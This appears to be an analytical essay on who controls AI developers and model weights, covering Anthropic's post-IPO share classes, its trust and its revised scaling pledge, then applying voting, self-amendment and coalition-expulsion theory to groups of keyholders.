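Anthropic changed the balance again in November 2026, when it sold the public 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* points out that Class A was the only one of five share classes for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the sale, describes how the votes are divided:

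| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| F | A company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally, the election and removal of most directors |

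The single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares Anthropic issues. The seven founders decide together how to vote it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them are enough, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions need more. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders.

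Four founders can thus usually decide who fills the board seats that do not belong to the trust. Before the sale, according to loops, the trust had four of seven seats. If the board keeps that size, three trustees might choose four directors and four founders might choose the other three. The two groups of keyholders are separate, but the founders are less independent of management because they include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.

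In the filing, Anthropic justifies this arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes, the first Anthropic's leaders had ever had, would help protect them from outside shareholders. This answers part of the old criticism, since new investors who care only about profit cannot outvote the founders. Amazon and Google have even less formal influence because both hold Class N shares, which do not vote on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

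But thezvi also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the failsafe has moved away from the investors and toward the people whom the trust oversees. Trustees would now have to consider whether a decision would unite the founders and employees against it, rather than the investors.

According to thezvi, Anthropic employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so those who have given up more personal profit have more say. This may make them more loyal to the mission than ordinary stockholders, but they would still be employees voting on whether to weaken a body that might restrict their employer's work. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to influence who oversaw the company, whereas Anthropic's staff may be able to do so by voting.

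The founders' control has no fixed end date, but a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment. Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust does not, and the trust keeps its majority for as long as its own stock remains in force.

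After the founders' share expires, the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. The filing also provides for the trust losing its stock, in which case directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. That purpose is a weaker safeguard than a body that can dismiss directors, and its wording can change. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter had promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions replaced this phrase with "long term benefit".

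Even a secure right to appoint directors does little if the trust does not use it. The trust had the right to a majority on the board, but one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others, with the chief executive normally able to break a tie.

Anthropic's partners have no votes, just as Microsoft had none at OpenAI in 2023, but they still have some influence. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi. These contracts bind both sides, but a company that depends on two suppliers for so much of its computing has reason to consider how they would react to a dispute on its board.

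### A pledge the company could withdraw

Anthropic has also changed a limit on its own conduct. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, the company set out the safety measures it would need before training or releasing more capable models, and pledged to pause if they were not ready. It did not need anyone outside the company to agree to a change. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's announcement as reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

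The policy gave the trustees a right to be consulted about changes but did not require their consent. They could object to a change and later replace the directors they had elected. In joint-control terms, the board was the only keyholder for the pledge, and it was also in charge of the company that the pledge was meant to restrain.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It has kept to this view. In thezvi's reading of the stock-market filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does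 too.

This reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one company might reduce its influence without making AI any safer, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need revision. An unamendable pledge could have forced Anthropic to keep a promise that no longer served its purpose.

A pledge to pause restrains a company mainly when pausing would hurt it, and pausing hurts most when competitors are close behind. The new exception covers that situation. Competitors only had to keep building models to bring about the change, without threatening anyone or winning a vote. Anthropic's board could then decide that keeping the old promise would do the company too much harm.

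Anthropic could have made the pledge harder to withdraw, without making it permanent, by requiring the trustees' consent or a delay of several months between announcing a weaker policy and applying it. Requiring consent would have given the decision to people with no financial interest in the company, though the failsafe might still have allowed others to overrule them. A delay would have given regulators, customers and employees time to object while the old limits still applied. Either would also have made a mistaken policy slower to fix, and in a close race Anthropic might have found even a few months too long.

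## When a rule for changing rules is stable

Anthropic's board withdrew its pledge to pause by following the policy's own rule for changes. A rule that restrains the people who can change it lasts only while too few of them want to change it. Economists have worked out when such rules last in groups that vote on their own voting rule, expel members or admit new ones. Legal philosophers have asked whether a rule for changing rules can lawfully change itself.

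### Voting on the voting rule

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe a voting rule by a single number, s. A change to the status quo passes if at least s of the n voters support it. A constitution is a pair of such numbers, (s, S), where s voters can pass an ordinary decision and S voters can change s. In joint control, s is the threshold in the operating rule and S is the threshold in the amendment rule.

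A constitution that requires s votes for ordinary decisions and S votes to change s is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than S voters prefer s′ to s. Some groups also use s as the threshold for changing s. Their rule is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than s voters prefer s′ to s.

California's rules for approving school bonds failed this test. Until 2000, according to Barberà and Jackson, the bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement by ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4%, less than either the old requirement or the new one.

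In this theory, voters care about the threshold s only because it affects later decisions. When they choose s, they do not yet know which side they will take, only how likely they are to support a change. Whether one voter supports a change is independent of whether the others do. A voter gains 1 if his or her side wins and nothing otherwise. Each voter therefore prefers the lowest threshold at which, if exactly that many voters supported a change, he or she would probably be one of them.

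Suppose seven keyholders will later vote on whether to release a model's weights. Four are eager, and each will support the release with a probability of 99%. Three are cautious, and each will support it with a probability of 1%. If exactly two keyholders support the release, both are almost certainly eager, so each eager keyholder has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If three support it, the chance is about three-quarters. Eager keyholders therefore want a threshold of three, the lowest number at which they are more likely than not to be among the supporters. If five support the release, they are probably the four eager keyholders and one cautious one, so each cautious keyholder has only a one-in-three chance of being among them. With six supporters the chance is two in three, so the cautious keyholders want a threshold of six.

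If the group uses the same threshold for releases and for changing the threshold, only thresholds of five and six are self-stable. At five, the four eager keyholders would like a lower threshold but are one vote short. At four, they have enough votes to lower it to three. At three, the cautious keyholders have enough votes to raise it again. Everyone would raise a threshold of one or two and lower a threshold of seven.

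If releases still required five keyholders but any three could change that requirement, the threshold would be unstable in both directions, because keyholders eager to release could lower it and cautious ones could raise it.

### When a stable rule exists

For groups that use one rule for everything, Barberà and Jackson prove four main results:

- If all voters are equally likely to support change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule when n is odd. When n is even, a threshold of exactly half is self-stable too.
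- If there are two kinds of voter, as in the example, there is always at least one self-stable rule.
- If there are three or more kinds, there may be none.
- If the group rules out thresholds below a simple majority, there is always at least one.

The first result holds even if every voter is 99% likely to oppose change. Such a group still does not want a high threshold, because each voter is more likely to be in the larger camp than in the smaller one, whichever camp that turns out to be, and so wants the larger camp to win.

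The example for the third result has five voters. Three support change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. At a threshold of two, the last two voters can raise it to three. At three, the first three can lower it to two. At four, the first four can lower it to three. Nobody wants one or five, so the group never settles on a threshold.

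A separate threshold for amendments solves this problem. Whatever the voters' probabilities, a constitution is self-stable if it requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that requirement. A constitution is also always self-stable if its threshold for ordinary decisions, s, is the median voter's favourite and its threshold for amendments, S, is a simple majority or more. But this s has to suit the particular group, and the constitution may stop being stable when opinions change.

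The common combination of a simple majority for decisions and two-thirds for amendments is not guaranteed to be stable. In another of Barberà and Jackson's examples, 11 of 16 voters are each 99% likely to support change and the other five are each 1% likely to. The 11 would prefer a decision threshold below a majority, and they have enough votes to adopt one because they are more than two-thirds of the group. Roughly, the combination is stable if between one-third and two-thirds of the voters are more inclined to support change than a weighted average of the others.

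Barberà and Jackson stress that they are predicting which constitutions last, not recommending any. In their model, requiring unanimity for amendments always keeps a constitution stable because at least one voter is always satisfied enough to object. In practice, losing a single key would also block every amendment.

### Can an amendment rule change itself?

A constitution with two thresholds, s and S, does not specify who can change S. Barberà and Jackson assume that S voters can change it. In a footnote, they credit Randy Calvert with observing that a third threshold could govern changes to (s, S), a fourth could govern changes to the third, and so on.

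The Danish jurist Alf Ross found a deeper problem with a rule that governs its own amendment, which he raised in *On Law and Justice* (1958) and returned to in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). Suppose people can change a constitution only by procedure P, and they use P to enact a rule that they can change it only by procedure Q from now on. The new rule gets its validity from the old one but contradicts it, and no valid argument has a conclusion that contradicts its premises. Ross also doubted that a rule referring to itself has a complete meaning.

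Denmark had already used its amendment rule to change that same rule, the step Ross found puzzling. Its old constitution required 45% of the whole electorate to approve an amendment. In 1953, 45.8% approved a new constitution, which requires only 40% for later amendments and is still in force.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Ross's first version in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). Hart argued that a law can refer to itself without becoming meaningless if it also refers to other things, as an amendment clause does. He also thought that the old clause can be read as applying until it is replaced. The old and new procedures then apply at different times, so they do not contradict each other.

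Ross instead proposed an unwritten higher rule requiring people to obey the authority named in the amendment clause until that authority appoints a successor, and then to obey the successor. This explains how power passes lawfully from P to Q, but it ends the regress with a rule that no legal procedure can change.

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber concluded that self-amendment can be lawful even if it is logically contradictory. On his account, legal rules have authority because officials and the public accept them, not because someone can deduce them from earlier rules. Suber had also invented Nomic, a game in which players move by changing the rules. Some of its rules are "immutable", but players can make them mutable by unanimous vote and then amend them like any others.

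In any case, a device that checks signatures works the way Hart's reading describes. It applies the rule currently installed, and if a replacement is valid under that rule, the device applies the replacement from then on. It is harder for designers to determine whether another clause can protect the amendment rule.

Suppose five of seven keyholders can amend anything in their charter, and the designers add a clause that no keyholder can be removed without consenting. Five keyholders could repeal this clause and then remove the other two. Requiring six votes to repeal the consent clause would not help, because five keyholders could repeal that requirement first. Each further clause of this kind would only add another step.

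The US Constitution's amendment rule may have a weakness. Article V provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not expressly protect that guarantee from repeal. Legal scholars disagree about whether an ordinary amendment could delete the guarantee and a later one could then take away a state's equal vote.

A clause can end the regress by also applying to changes to itself, for example by requiring a keyholder's consent both to remove that keyholder and to change the consent requirement. If Hart is right, such a clause is logically consistent. But somebody still has to interpret it. Under the US Senate's rules, ending debate on a rule change requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 2013, a majority of 52 to 48 instead reinterpreted an existing rule so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. In effect,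 a simple majority was enough to change what the rule meant without changing its text.

### Coalitions that can expel their members

Barberà and Jackson assume that the voters stay the same. But a faction without enough votes to change a rule might have enough to change who votes. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study groups that can expel members and in which no promise is binding.

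In a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, each member has some power, which can represent votes. A coalition with more than a given share of the power can expel everyone else. Those who remain divide the benefits in proportion to their power, and those expelled get nothing, so every member wants to stay and to have fewer partners. A coalition also has to consider whether some of its own members might later expel the rest. The model calls a coalition self-enforcing if none of the smaller coalitions able to take it over is itself self-enforcing.

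If every keyholder has one vote and more than half can expel the others, one can find the stable sizes by starting with the smallest group:

1. One keyholder has nobody to expel, so a group of one is stable.
2. In a group of two, neither keyholder has more than half of the votes, so two is stable.
3. In a group of three, two keyholders can expel the third and then be safe from each other, so three shrinks to two.
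4. In a group of four, expulsion takes three votes. But a group of three would shrink to two, so one of the three would lose his or her place. If the three cannot be sure which of them it would be, they all have reason to refuse. Four is stable.
5. In groups of five, six or seven, any four keyholders can expel the rest and then be safe. These groups all shrink to four.
6. In a group of eight, expulsion takes at least five votes, and groups of five, six and seven are all unstable. Eight is stable.

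The stable sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. If expulsion takes at least two-thirds of the votes, the same method gives 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. Two of three and four of six are still enough to expel the rest, so groups of three and six still shrink. But four of seven are too few. Five or six of the seven could expel the others, but neither five nor six is a stable size, so some of those who remained could be expelled next. A group of seven is therefore stable.

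Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that when power is slightly unequal and a majority can expel members, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7 and 15. A group of two is stable only if its members have equal votes. Otherwise, the stronger member has just over half of the power and can expel the weaker. A group of three is stable because if two members expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the other.

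| Keyholders at the start | Size they end at if more than half can expel, with equal votes | Size they end at if two-thirds can expel, with equal votes | Size they end at if more than half can expel, with slightly unequal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
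| 11 | 8 | 11 | 7 |

Seven equal keyholders shrink to four under majority rule, but a tiny inequality in their votes is enough to keep all seven. The two-thirds result is more robust, because the stable sizes stay the same when votes are slightly unequal. With equal votes, however, it depends on whether expulsion takes at least two-thirds or more than two-thirds. If it takes more than two-thirds, two of three keyholders are no longer enough to expel the third, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, so seven would shrink to five.

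A group of seven keyholders would also shrink to five if the rule required five votes however many keyholders remained. Once five had expelled the other two, each of the five could veto further expulsions and would be permanently safe. If the rule instead required two-thirds of the remaining keyholders, four of the five could later expel the fifth. Protecting the survivors of an expulsion can therefore make the expulsion more likely.

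A large share of the votes does not guarantee a keyholder's place either. Suppose three keyholders have 3, 4 and 5 votes, and a fourth has 10. The first three together have 12 of the 22 votes and can expel the fourth by majority. The fourth could ally with one or two of them and outvote the rest, but it would then have more than half of the new coalition's votes and could expel its allies. If they foresee this, they will refuse to help, and the fourth will be expelled despite having the most votes.

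When keyholders have equal power, the theory does not predict who will be expelled. If seven keyholders share a benefit equally, each gets one-seventh. If a random four expel the rest, each of the seven has a four-in-seven chance of getting a quarter, which is also one-seventh on average. Nobody therefore gains on average by agreeing in advance to such a purge, but the first four to form a group would each increase their share to a quarter.

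### Admitting people who will vote

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015), written in 1999, describes a club that votes by majority in every period on how many members to have. People join in a fixed order, and the most recent members leave first. Members who join later want the club to be larger than earlier members do.

Each change in a club's size also changes who votes next. Suppose a club has 13 members and its median voter would prefer 12. If the club shrinks to 12, its new median voter will cut it to 10 and keep it there. In Roberts's example, a voter's loss is the square of the distance between the club's size and the voter's ideal. Staying at 13 gives the current median voter a loss of 1 in every period. Shrinking to 12 gives that voter no loss at first, then a loss of 4 in every later period. The voter therefore keeps the club at 13 to avoid ending up at 10, provided the next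 period matters at least a quarter as much as the present one.

The same reasoning can block admissions. Roberts suggests the European Union as an example of a club whose members share the cost of something they can all use. In such clubs, the median voter always wants some growth, but the club stops growing if its members foresee that newcomers would admit too many more. If it does grow, it may change size at least four times before it settles, with the steps getting larger until the last one.

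Clubs shrink when each member would like fewer partners. Members who care little about being excluded later, or little about the future, may vote for a cut that will eventually lead to their own exclusion. If exclusion would be bad enough for them, they reject such cuts, and each stable size can be twice the one below it, as it is for equal keyholders under majority rule.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended this approach to constitutions and coalitions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). They found that an arrangement can last because the alternatives that enough people prefer would not last. This can prevent improvements. For example, an absolute ruler might prefer to share some power with a parliament, but refuse because the parliament would later take the rest.

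States that guard an AI system could refuse a useful new keyholder for the same reason. One remedy is to limit what newcomers can vote on. MacAskill's plan does this to some extent, since countries that buy equity can vote on the project's decisions but do not count as founders. However, such limits give newcomers less reason to join.

### Where states and companies depart from the models

All these models assume that members know roughly what the others want. Barberà and Jackson expect a self-stable constitution to last only while a society's views have some continuity. Among states, one election can break that continuity. If one of the three cautious keyholders in the earlier example became eager, the five eager keyholders could lower the threshold from five to three. If that keyholder then became cautious again, the three cautious keyholders could raise the threshold to six. But while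 it was three, any three eager keyholders could have released the weights, which no later vote could undo. Companies are more predictable because most want profit, but a takeover can replace the people in charge.

The models also leave out pressure from outside the group. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, distinguish internal threats to a regime, such as palace coups, from external ones, such as mass protests. The expulsion model covers only internal threats. A state might also face sanctions or military threats, and three of OpenAI's directors gave up their seats in 2023 under pressure mostly from people without a vote on the board. Outsiders can also protect a keyholder, if a court or a powerful ally would reverse an expulsion.

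The assumption that expulsion takes full effect fits companies better than states. A court can order a company to treat a dismissed director's vote as void, but it has little control over how a government uses data centres on its own territory. With a split secret, even validly expelled keyholders have working shares until enough people delete their shares. If seven equal keyholders decide by majority and any three shares can unlock the weights, four who expel the other three might create a rival instead of a smaller partnership.

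The assumption that expelling a member leaves the project's value unchanged is probably the one that fits states least well. When four of seven equal partners expel the rest, each survivor's share rises from one-seventh to one-quarter, so the four gain only if the project loses less than three-sevenths (about 43%) of its value. With equal votes and a two-thirds rule, the model predicts that seven of MacAskill's nine founders would expel the other two, but the seven would gain only if the project lost less than 22% of its value. Expelling two countries that supply essential chip-making equipment could easily reduce its value by more than that. A founder that contributes little beyond its vote has much less protection from expulsion.

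Companies may find a partner easier to replace, and they can also make promises that courts will enforce. In the expulsion model, a group of seven keyholders is stable under a two-thirds rule because any five who expelled the other two would then risk being expelled by each other. If five companies could sign a binding contract not to expel one another, they would lose that reason to keep the other two.
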